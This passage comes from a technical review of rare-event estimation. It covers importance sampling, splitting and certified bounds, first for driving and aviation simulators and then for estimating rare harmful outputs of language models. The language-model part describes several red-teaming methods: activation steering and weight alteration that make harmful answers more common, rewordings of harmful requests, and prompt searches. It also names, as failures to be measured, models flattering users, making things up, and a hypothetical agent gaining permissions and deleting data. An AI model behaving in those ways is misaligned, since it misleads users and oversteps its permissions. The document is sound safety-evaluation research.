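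They therefore use |log₁₀(p̂/p)|, which is 1 for an estimate ten times too high or ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Each method's score is the 95th percentile of this error over repeated estimates. This score suits safety work better because it penalizes false reassurance, but it still ignores the worst 5% of estimates. It also requires the true probability, so testers can use it to rank methods on test problems but not to check whether a particular estimate is wrong.

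### Nominal draws, more searches and crude counts

The simplest safeguard is a defensive mixture, which takes some of the draws from the nominal distribution. If 1,000 of the 10,000 draws in the two-sided example were nominal, there would be a 97% chance that none fell below −4, in which case the estimate would still be half the true value. If one did fall below −4, its weight of about 10 would add 0.001, and the estimate would be 16 times too high.

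The mixture does make the error detectable with a large enough sample. About 95,000 nominal draws would give a 95% chance of at least one failure on the negative side. Reaching a 10% relative error would take about eight million draws in all, five times as many as crude Monte Carlo, because half the failure probability has to be estimated from the nominal draws alone, which are only a tenth of the total.

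A better remedy is to find both failure modes first. With half the draws centred at 4 and half at −4, reaching a 10% relative error takes 451 draws, the same as for the one-sided system. Independent searches from different starting points can help find the modes. But if only 5% of searches end in a particular mode, it takes 59 searches to have a 95% chance of finding it. How often searches reach a mode depends on the search algorithm and its reward, so a mode can be hard to find even if it accounts for most of the failure probability.

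Some systems have too many likely failures to list. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* tests a system with five normally distributed disturbances that fails when their combined distance from zero is too large. The most likely failures are therefore all the points on the surface of a five-dimensional ball. The failure probability was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Cross-entropy proposals made of 25, 50 or 75 normal distributions all underestimated it and reported small errors, although the estimates got closer to the true value as distributions were added.

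A crude Monte Carlo check needs many runs to expose a wrong estimate. In the two-sided example, 10,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is consistent with both the estimate and the true value. With 300,000 runs, the tester would expect about 9.5 failures if the estimate were right and would typically see 19, which is good evidence that the estimate is wrong. But crude Monte Carlo could measure this probability directly with 1.6 million runs, so the check works best for more common failures, for which importance sampling is least needed.

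### Bounds designed to err on the high side

The bounds that Arief and colleagues estimate with their method, Deep-PrAE, rely on a property they call *orthogonal monotonicity*: if a set of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme still causes a failure. Every run milder than a safe run must then also be safe, so each safe run defines a box of safe disturbances between zero and its own values. Counting everything outside these boxes as a failure therefore includes every real failure.

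In the two-sided example, suppose the safe draws lie between 0.5 and 3.9. They certify everything from 0 to 3.9 but nothing below 0, so the upper bound is just over 50%. The bound is useless as an estimate, but it shows that nobody has tested the negative side. Adding one safe run at −3.9 lowers the bound to 9.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 1.5 times the true probability.

With several disturbances, the boxes have a jagged outline with many corners, and a good proposal would need a component for each important corner. Deep-PrAE therefore smooths the outline:

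1. Collect safe and failing runs with any sampler, such as the cross-entropy method.
2. Train a neural network to separate them.
3. Lower the network's threshold for predicting failure until every point it calls safe lies inside the certified boxes.
4. Find the locally most likely points of the predicted failure region one at a time, leaving out the part that earlier points already cover. The network's boundary is made of flat pieces, so an optimizer for mixed-integer problems can do this.
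5. Draw from a mixture of normal distributions centred on these points, and estimate the probability of the predicted failure region.

The last step needs only the network, not the simulator. If the assumptions hold, the result has only a small, chosen probability of falling below the true failure probability by more than a chosen margin. A poor network loosens this upper bound but doesn't invalidate it. The same idea gives a lower bound, because if one run fails, all more extreme runs must fail too.

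In a test with two disturbances and a failure probability as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, a cross-entropy proposal with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low but mostly reported an error below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE's bounds contained the true probability every time, even though it learned from the same flawed cross-entropy samples. Using the boxes without a network gave upper bounds up to a hundred times looser. The extended paper adds a test on a ten-step random walk, where the upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

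In the most realistic test, one car followed another for a minute while the lead car changed its throttle at random every four seconds. Arief and colleagues could not check the bounds against the true crash rate, because crude Monte Carlo produced no crashes. They report that about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds of computing, would be enough to tell whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, while crude Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months.

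That conclusion depends on monotonicity. The evidence for it is a set of plots showing crashes for pairs of disturbances taken from five of the 15, with the others held fixed. The plots are encouraging but do not prove that monotonicity holds for all 15 together. For example, harder braking early could slow both cars enough to make later braking harmless. Monotonicity often fails in aircraft encounters, where an intruder that climbs slightly may cause a collision, while one that climbs steeply passes safely overhead.

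The method also requires a known, light-tailed disturbance distribution, and its bounds become loose as disturbances are added. If each of 15 independent disturbances is dangerous in only one direction, even a safe run with all 15 at three standard deviations would leave 2% of nominal runs uncertified, so a tight bound needs many overlapping boxes. In a talk on this work, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) calls scaling to high-dimensional problems a major challenge and recommends the method when an upper bound is sufficient, but not when the tester needs an accurate failure rate.

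### Errors in the nominal distribution

All these safeguards address sampling errors and take the nominal distribution as given. The accuracy tests of rare-event methods do the same, comparing an estimate with the simulator's own failure probability. If the simulator's disturbances are unrealistic, even a perfect estimate of that probability is still wrong for the real system.

Suppose a system fails when one disturbance exceeds a threshold. The tester believes that its standard deviation is 1, but it is really 1.1:

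| Threshold | Failure probability, standard deviation 1 | Failure probability, standard deviation 1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 3.5 × 10⁻² | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 |

The same 10% error distorts the estimate more as failures become rarer. At a threshold of 4, each 1% error in the standard deviation changes the failure probability by about 17%. To keep the relative error in that probability at 10%, the tester would need about 14,000 independent recordings to estimate the standard deviation. Importance sampling needs only 451 simulated runs for the same precision, so in this example collecting the data is harder than running the simulations.

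Those 14,000 recordings would be enough only if the distribution were normal. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation looks similar in the middle, and puts 5.2% of its values more than two standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.6% for the normal. But it is 22 times as likely to produce a value above a threshold of 4. A model can therefore match everyday data closely and still be badly wrong about the extremes that cause failures.

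An estimate can also be wrong because it treats correlated disturbances as independent. Suppose a system fails when the sum of ten disturbances is more than four standard deviations above its mean, where the standard deviation is calculated as if the disturbances were independent. If each pair has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the sum is 90% higher and the failure probability is nearly 60 times as high. Successive wind gusts or sensor errors could easily be correlated this much.

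With importance sampling, testing such assumptions takes little extra computation. The outcome of each run depends on the disturbances, not on how likely they were, so the tester can keep the same runs and recalculate their weights with a different p(x). In the first example, the 451 draws that give a 10% relative error for a standard deviation of 1 also give about 9% for a standard deviation of 1.1. The tester could therefore report the failure probability over a range of plausible nominal distributions without further simulation, as long as the proposal still covers the failures that matter under each.

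### What recorded data can and cannot check

A simulator often combines recorded data with assumptions. In aviation, radar recordings show how aircraft approach each other, but the pilots' fixed five-second response in Lee and colleagues' simulator is an assumption.

Driving studies have a similar gap, because recorded traffic contains little data from the moments before a crash, when the simulated drivers' reactions matter most. In the car-following test, Arief and colleagues simply modelled each change in the lead driver's throttle as a normal random variable.

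Two simulations can agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same inaccurate model. Feng and colleagues found the same crash rate in simulations of trained and normal traffic, which confirmed that their weights were right. But both rates came from the same model of how people drive, so the comparison did not test that model.

The direct test would be to compare the simulated failure rate with the real one, but real failures are so rare that measuring their rate takes a great deal of driving. Arief and colleagues give about 1.5 accidents per 100 million miles as the human rate that a self-driving car should improve on. A fleet that matched this rate would need to drive about 670 million miles to have ten accidents, which would measure the rate only to within about 32%. By then, its developers would probably have changed the software. Testers can check a simulation sooner by comparing it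 with recordings of more frequent events, such as hard braking or near misses, but the logistic example shows that agreement on common events is weak evidence of agreement on rare ones.

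## Rare failures of language models

In driving and aviation simulations, the nominal distribution is often the hardest part to check. With a language model, the tester can get most of it directly from the system under test. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software draws one at random using these probabilities. The tokens are the disturbances, the text so far is the state, and the product of the token probabilities is p(x), the exact probability of the whole answer.

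This exactness holds only for the sampling settings used in the test. At a temperature setting of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while at 0 it always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has a single fixed answer. The tester also can't learn from the model which prompts people will send. When the model converses with users or operates other software, the tester again needs a simulator of those users or that software.

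The tester also has to define failure, and usually relies on a *judge*, often another language model, to identify failures. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model will seem to fail about once in 10,000 answers. No sampling method can correct this, because they all estimate how often the judge flags an answer.

Even rare failures matter because language models are used so often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen 2,500 times a day.

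Let Q(c) be the probability that the answer to prompt c is a failure, and D(c) the share of all prompts that are c. The overall failure probability is

Σ D(c) Q(c)

Some studies fix the prompt and estimate Q(c), where all the randomness is in the answer. Others study how failures are spread over D(c).

### Asking the same question ten thousand times

Safety tests often sample one answer per prompt, which says little about Q(c). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five models trained to refuse them. They used no tricks to get around the refusals. For each request, they compared the answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 answers at temperature 1:

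| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could account for some of the increase. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 answers would flag 63% of requests at least once. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, the Olmo result would limit their rate for that model to at most about one in 50,000 answers.

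### Steering the model towards failure

Sampling ten thousand answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is the same model with its internal activations shifted, a technique called *activation steering*. They run the model on safe and unsafe examples, average the activations at one layer for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model writes makes harmful answers more common.

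Two further changes keep the proposal close to the original model. At each token, the sampler mixes the steered model's probabilities with the original ones. After a set number of tokens, it switches to the original model, so later tokens do not affect the weight. The switch probably does little to reduce the number of failures sampled, since a model tends to commit to refusing or complying early in its answer. The mixing has the same weakness as Lipkis and Agogino's per-step mixture, because it limits the weight of each token but not the weight of a long answer.

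The tester chooses only three numbers: the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. Angell and colleagues choose them from a grid with the cross-entropy criterion, using a tenth of the requests, and then use the same settings for every request.

They report matching crude Monte Carlo's results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. At that failure rate, 500 crude Monte Carlo samples would include a failure only about 5% of the time.

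The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. Each request's reference value comes from 10,000 ordinary answers, which contain one failure on average when the true failure rate Q(c) is 10⁻⁴. The comparison also leaves out requests with no failures in the reference run. When Q(c) is 10⁻⁴, this removes 37% of requests, and the remaining reference values are 58% too high on average.

The method also works for failures that the user didn't request. It estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made things up when asked leading but harmless questions. It was at least as accurate as crude Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

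### Training an altered copy of the model

Steering requires examples of the failure, which may be unavailable if the failure is rare enough. Yang and colleagues' method, *Iterative Unalignment*, does not require examples. It uses a copy of the model with slightly altered weights as the proposal, which can change the model's behavior in many more ways than adding one vector to the activations.

The tester has to supply a *surrogate*, a differentiable score that tends to rise as failure becomes more likely. If the failure is that an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the surrogate could be the probability of issuing a delete command, whether or not the agent has the permissions. Harmless runs with high scores only waste samples, because the final estimate uses the strict definition of failure and counts them as zero. Failures with low scores are a bigger problem,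 because training may make them rarer under the proposal and leave them out of the sample.

Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw 128 texts from the current copy.
2. Calculate the surrogate for each text, and a penalty for how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's.
3. Change the copy's weights in the direction that raises the surrogate minus λ times the penalty.
4. Raise λ if the importance weights have become too uneven, and lower it if they are more even than necessary.

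If λ is too small, the copy learns to produce only a few kinds of failure, and if λ is too large, it hardly fails at all. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the copy from the original, averaged over the copy's own texts. In this direction, the divergence can be small even when the copy misses a kind of failure, so the penalty discourages the copy from concentrating on a few kinds but does not guarantee that it covers them all. Yang and colleagues chose this direction because they can measure it reliably from the texts they have.

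After 300 rounds, they freeze the copy, draw new texts and calculate the usual importance sampling estimate.

### How well the altered copy works

To check estimates near one in a billion, Yang and colleagues needed events with known probabilities. In most of their 319 events, a particular token appears somewhere in a short text. For these events, the tester can replace the yes-or-no outcome with the sum of the probabilities that the model gives that token at each position until the token first appears. The average of this sum over ordinary texts is exactly the probability that the token appears, and even texts without the token contribute to the average.

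For the rarest token tested in 50-token texts, with a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁹, about a million ordinary texts gave a reference value with a relative error of 0.74%. At that precision per text, about 5,600 texts would give a relative error of 10%, fewer than the 38,400 used to train the proposal. Single-token events are therefore useful for testing Iterative Unalignment, but their probabilities can be estimated without it. Few real failures can be estimated from so few ordinary texts.

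The next table gives, for GPT-2 Small, the number of texts needed for an estimate to be within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. The first two rows are geometric means over ten tokens each, and the last column includes training.

| Event | Length in tokens | Probability | Crude Monte Carlo | Iterative Unalignment, after training | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
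| One rare token | 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", any order | 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02-fold |

For single tokens in this range of probabilities, the average saving was more than 800-fold at every text length and accuracy requirement plotted. The savings are much smaller for combinations of tokens, partly because these events are more common. But the event in which the tokens can appear in any order also needs more samples than the rarer event in which their order is fixed, because the proposal has to cover every order. For common events, training takes far more computation than it saves.

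The accuracy is also modest. With 128 texts per estimate after training, the 95th percentile of the error averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15, for single tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. An estimate for an event with probability 10⁻⁸ could plausibly fall between 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. This may be enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to compare two versions of a model whose risks differ by a factor of two.

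Yang and colleagues also trained steering vectors with the same surrogate and penalty, and these lost more of their advantage as the accuracy requirement tightened. Cross-entropy versions gave no measurable gain on the 50-token texts. The extra freedom to alter the weights therefore seems to help, at least when the surrogate is good. In the single-token tests, the surrogate was the log-probability of the target token itself, which is about as good a guide as possible.

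Gemma-2 is about 20 times larger than GPT-2, and Iterative Unalignment needed about four times as many texts on it for ten-token outputs. That was still tens of thousands of times fewer than crude Monte Carlo would need. Iterative Unalignment was also used on both models to estimate how often a simple classifier would rate a text as profane. For one such event on GPT-2, it needed 64 texts instead of 34,858. However, generating 34,858 texts takes about 160 seconds at the measured speed, less than the 213 seconds it took to train a proposal for a single token.

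### Copying promising partial answers

Splitting works without altering the model. A partly written answer is easy to save and copy, and the software draws each copy's next token with fresh randomness. Liu and colleagues adapt the *weighted ensemble*, a form of splitting from molecular simulation that copies promising runs and thins out ordinary ones, keeping the total constant.

1. Start N empty answers, each with weight 1/N.
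2. Let the original model extend every answer by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial answers into bins, so that answers in the same bin seem about equally likely to end in failure.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill the places by drawing from that bin's answers in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete. The estimate is the total weight of those that fail.

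Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers, 990 in an ordinary bin and 10 in a promising one. Each bin now gets 500 places. The promising bin keeps its total weight of 0.01, so each of its 500 answers has a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of them end in failure and no others do, the estimated probability of failure is 0.001.

The bins serve the same purpose as a level function, so a poor choice increases the variance of the estimate but does not bias it. A toxicity score can be a poor choice early on because it measures how toxic the text already is, and the first few words of a story may not indicate how it will end. Liu and colleagues therefore first group answers with similar internal activations in the language model, then switch to the toxicity score later in the text.

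They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. For one opening, in which a girl finds an old cabinet, they estimated a toxic-story rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from about one million stories sampled ordinarily. Each estimate in the table used 14,336 samples, a number that would yield only 0.18 toxic stories on average with crude Monte Carlo. The table shows results over 40 repetitions. The gain is the number of samples crude Monte Carlo would need divided by the number the method would need for the same precision.

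| How partial stories are sorted | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (layer 4), then toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Activations (layer 3, last token), then toxicity score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |

The spread between repetitions was larger than the mean in every case, so a single run would be unreliable even with the best sorting. At a gain of 2.16, reaching a 10% relative error would still take about 3.7 million samples. Sorting by toxicity throughout was worse than crude Monte Carlo even though 97% of its samples were toxic, so the share of failures is again a poor measure of a sampler's quality.

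Liu and colleagues say that their best versions outperform learned proposals, partly because their mean estimates are within 1% to 4% of the reference value. These differences are weak evidence because they are much smaller than the uncertainty in either value. The reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories, which gives it a relative error of about 28%, and the best method's mean over 40 repetitions is uncertain by about 25%. The standard deviations are better evidence. By the same formula, Liu and colleagues' implementation of the method from Angell and colleagues had a gain of about 0.6 on this prompt.

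They also ran the method on harmful requests to larger models. For three categories of request tested on Llama-3.1-8B, the failure rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, far higher than in the story test. With the same 1,024 samples, crude Monte Carlo should be about as precise as their method on the two categories with the highest failure rates.

A clearer advantage of the weighted ensemble is that its samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true failure rate for another story opening from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. From the old samples, the weighted ensemble gave estimates between 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, while two methods with learned proposals gave about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Those proposals were trained to produce the original failures and seldom produced the milder ones.

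### Rewriting whole texts with Markov chains

A tester can also begin with a complete text and keep revising it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a Markov chain method from chemical physics. Each step cuts the current text at a random position and lets the model write a new ending. If S is a score that rises towards failure, the chain accepts the new text with probability

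min(1, exp(λ[S(new) − S(old)]))

The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model generated the new ending. In the long run, the chain visits each text in proportion to p(x) exp(λS(x)), which is exponential tilting applied to the whole text. The testers run chains with several values of λ, use all the samples together to estimate the normalizing constant of each tilted distribution, and reweight the samples to recover the original distribution.

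Dorman and colleagues applied this to a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it writes something very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the chains reached scores whose probability was orders of magnitude too low for ordinary sampling to measure. The most extreme estimates are less certain, because doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly their own size. Dorman and colleagues claim only that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

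Many of the least readable samples repeated the same syllable dozens of times, unlike anything in the training stories, yet the model gave these texts a high probability. A developer could use this pattern to build a filter that takes little compute and stops a text when it starts repeating itself.

Yang and colleagues compared this method with their own on five single-token events, and gave the chains 38% more computing time:

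| True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The chains never produced the three rarest tokens, even though a standard convergence check showed no problem. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the chains' small local changes, which make isolated failures hard to find. The tilt may also have been too weak, since the chains made each of the two tokens they did find less than six times as common as in ordinary text. Yang and colleagues used the same range of λ for every event and did not tune it.

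### What each method requires

| Method | What guides it | Examples of failure | Access to the model | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal | A judge's yes-or-no verdict | Needed to build and tune the proposal | Weights | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Iterative Unalignment | A differentiable surrogate | Not needed | Weights, for training | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Weighted ensemble | A score for partial answers | Not needed | Ability to continue partial answers, plus activations for the best results | About 10⁻⁵ |
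| Markov chains | A smooth score for whole answers | Not needed | Ability to continue partial answers | About 10⁻⁵ |

An outside tester without the model's weights could use only the Markov chains or the weaker form of the weighted ensemble, and only if the provider lets users supply the beginning of an answer. A developer can use all four methods. For a failure that developers have seen a few times, steering is probably the easiest to set up. For a failure nobody has seen, they need a surrogate or a score, and the estimate will probably miss any kind of failure that the surrogate or score does not reward.

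All four become harder to use as answers get longer. Angell and colleagues show how to extend importance sampling to models that reason before they answer. The weight must then include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the answer, so it has many more factors and is more likely to degenerate. For conversations, they suggest simulating the user with another model, which reintroduces the problem of an unrealistic nominal distribution.

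### Failures spread over random prompts

At temperature 0, a model's answer to each prompt is fixed, so all the risk comes from the choice of prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study this case in very small models of one, two and four layers. They draw each prompt token independently from a simple distribution, such as English words weighted by how common they are, and estimate the probability that the model's next token will be a particular target. The true probabilities are between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for crude Monte Carlo to find most of these events even once.

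Two of their methods use importance sampling over prompts. One estimates how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score, and gives more probability to tokens that raise it more. It treats positions separately, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of tokens. The other can find such combinations, using a Markov chain that replaces one prompt token at a time. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

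A third method records the model's final internal activations for about 65,000 random prompts, without searching for prompts that fail. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which gives more than four billion artificial activations. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token.

Estimating the probability of a failure without finding one could be useful when failing prompts are practically impossible to find. Importance sampling and splitting both give an estimate of zero until they produce a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how likely it is.

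In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling beat this extrapolation from activations. But importance sampling often returned zero, which their error measure could not handle, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. When Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, importance sampling did much worse because it frequently found no suitable prompt for the rarest targets.

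Parulekar and Liu propose splitting on the activations instead. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations, then move samples through rising levels towards the region where the target token scores highest. The level is the target's score minus the highest score of any other token. The result is the probability under the fitted distribution, so any error in that distribution's tails carries over to the estimate. They attribute some severe underestimates to such errors.

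Whether splitting or Wu and Hilton's extrapolation is better depends on which errors matter more. Wu and Hilton measure error as p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, where p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate. The error is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The extrapolation does better by this measure because it tends to overestimate. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, splitting does better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model.

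### From test prompts to deployment

The tokens in a real prompt depend on one another, and small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised the estimated failure probability on Qwen2.5-7B from zero to 0.14. On Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The tiny starting values are impossible to check and may only mean that the proposal distribution missed the harmful answers. The higher estimates are easier to check, and ordinary sampling with the most dangerous rewordings quickly produced harmful answers.

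A few prompts can therefore account for most of the overall risk. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 people who ask a question use wordings with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, and one uses a wording with a failure probability of 0.14. The average failure probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and almost all of it comes from that one wording. A test set that omitted this wording would underestimate the risk more than a thousandfold, however accurately the tester measured each Q(c).

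Jones, Tong and colleagues address this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each prompt in a test set, and extrapolate from the highest values to the much larger number of prompts the model will receive after release. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is

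1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one prompt in 10,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one does is 63% for 10,000 prompts and almost 100% for 100,000. A test set of 1,000 prompts would probably contain none of them. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes the shapes that the upper end of a distribution usually takes. The tester can fit one of these shapes to the highest values observed and extend it beyond them.

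Because sampling took a lot of compute, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which the model can compute directly, as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. If the fixed answer always counts as a failure, its probability is a lower bound on Q(c), but it may be far below Q(c) when a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

Angell and colleagues replace the stand-in with their importance sampling estimates. They used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy. The second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and both probably contained rewordings of the same 309 requests. A deployed model can receive millions of times more prompts than the test set contains, many on subjects the set does not cover.

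Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts assume the test prompts resemble future ones and capture the upper end of the risk. They suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases. After release, a developer could track the highest failure probability seen so far and update the forecast, and so notice sooner if users had begun asking something new.

### Searching for likely prompts that cause failures

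In *red-teaming*, people attack a model to find prompts that cause failures. A search that rewards only failure may return a string of characters that no ordinary user would type, just as a search in a driving simulation may return an unavoidable last-second swerve. As in adaptive stress testing, testers could add the prompt's log-likelihood to the reward so that the search favors failures people are likely to encounter.

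Wu and Hilton's Markov chain method does something very similar. It visits prompts in proportion to

D(c) exp(M(c)/T)

where M(c) is the score that the model gives the target token and T is a temperature. The logarithm of this expression is log D(c) + M(c)/T, apart from a constant. It has the same form as the reward in adaptive stress testing, with the target's score in place of the negative miss distance. A high T keeps the chain close to ordinary prompts, and a low T pushes it harder towards failure. Wu and Hilton built the chain from an existing attack algorithm by making it favour replacement tokens that are common in the prompt distribution.

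To test realistic prompts, the tester needs a distribution D(c) that covers natural language. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the prompts with a second language model, which would also provide their probabilities. But these would be the probabilities of that model writing each prompt, so they would be relevant to deployment only to the extent that real users write like the model.

Like any single failure path, the most likely failing prompt is almost no evidence of how often the model fails. To turn the search into an estimate, the tester needs the importance weight of each prompt. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can serve as a proposal if the tester can compute these weights. This is possible for a language model trained to write failure-inducing prompts, because the model assigns a probability to everything it writes. It usually isn't possible for a person, or for an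 algorithm that keeps only the best prompt it has found, so their prompts are evidence that a failure exists but not of how common it is.
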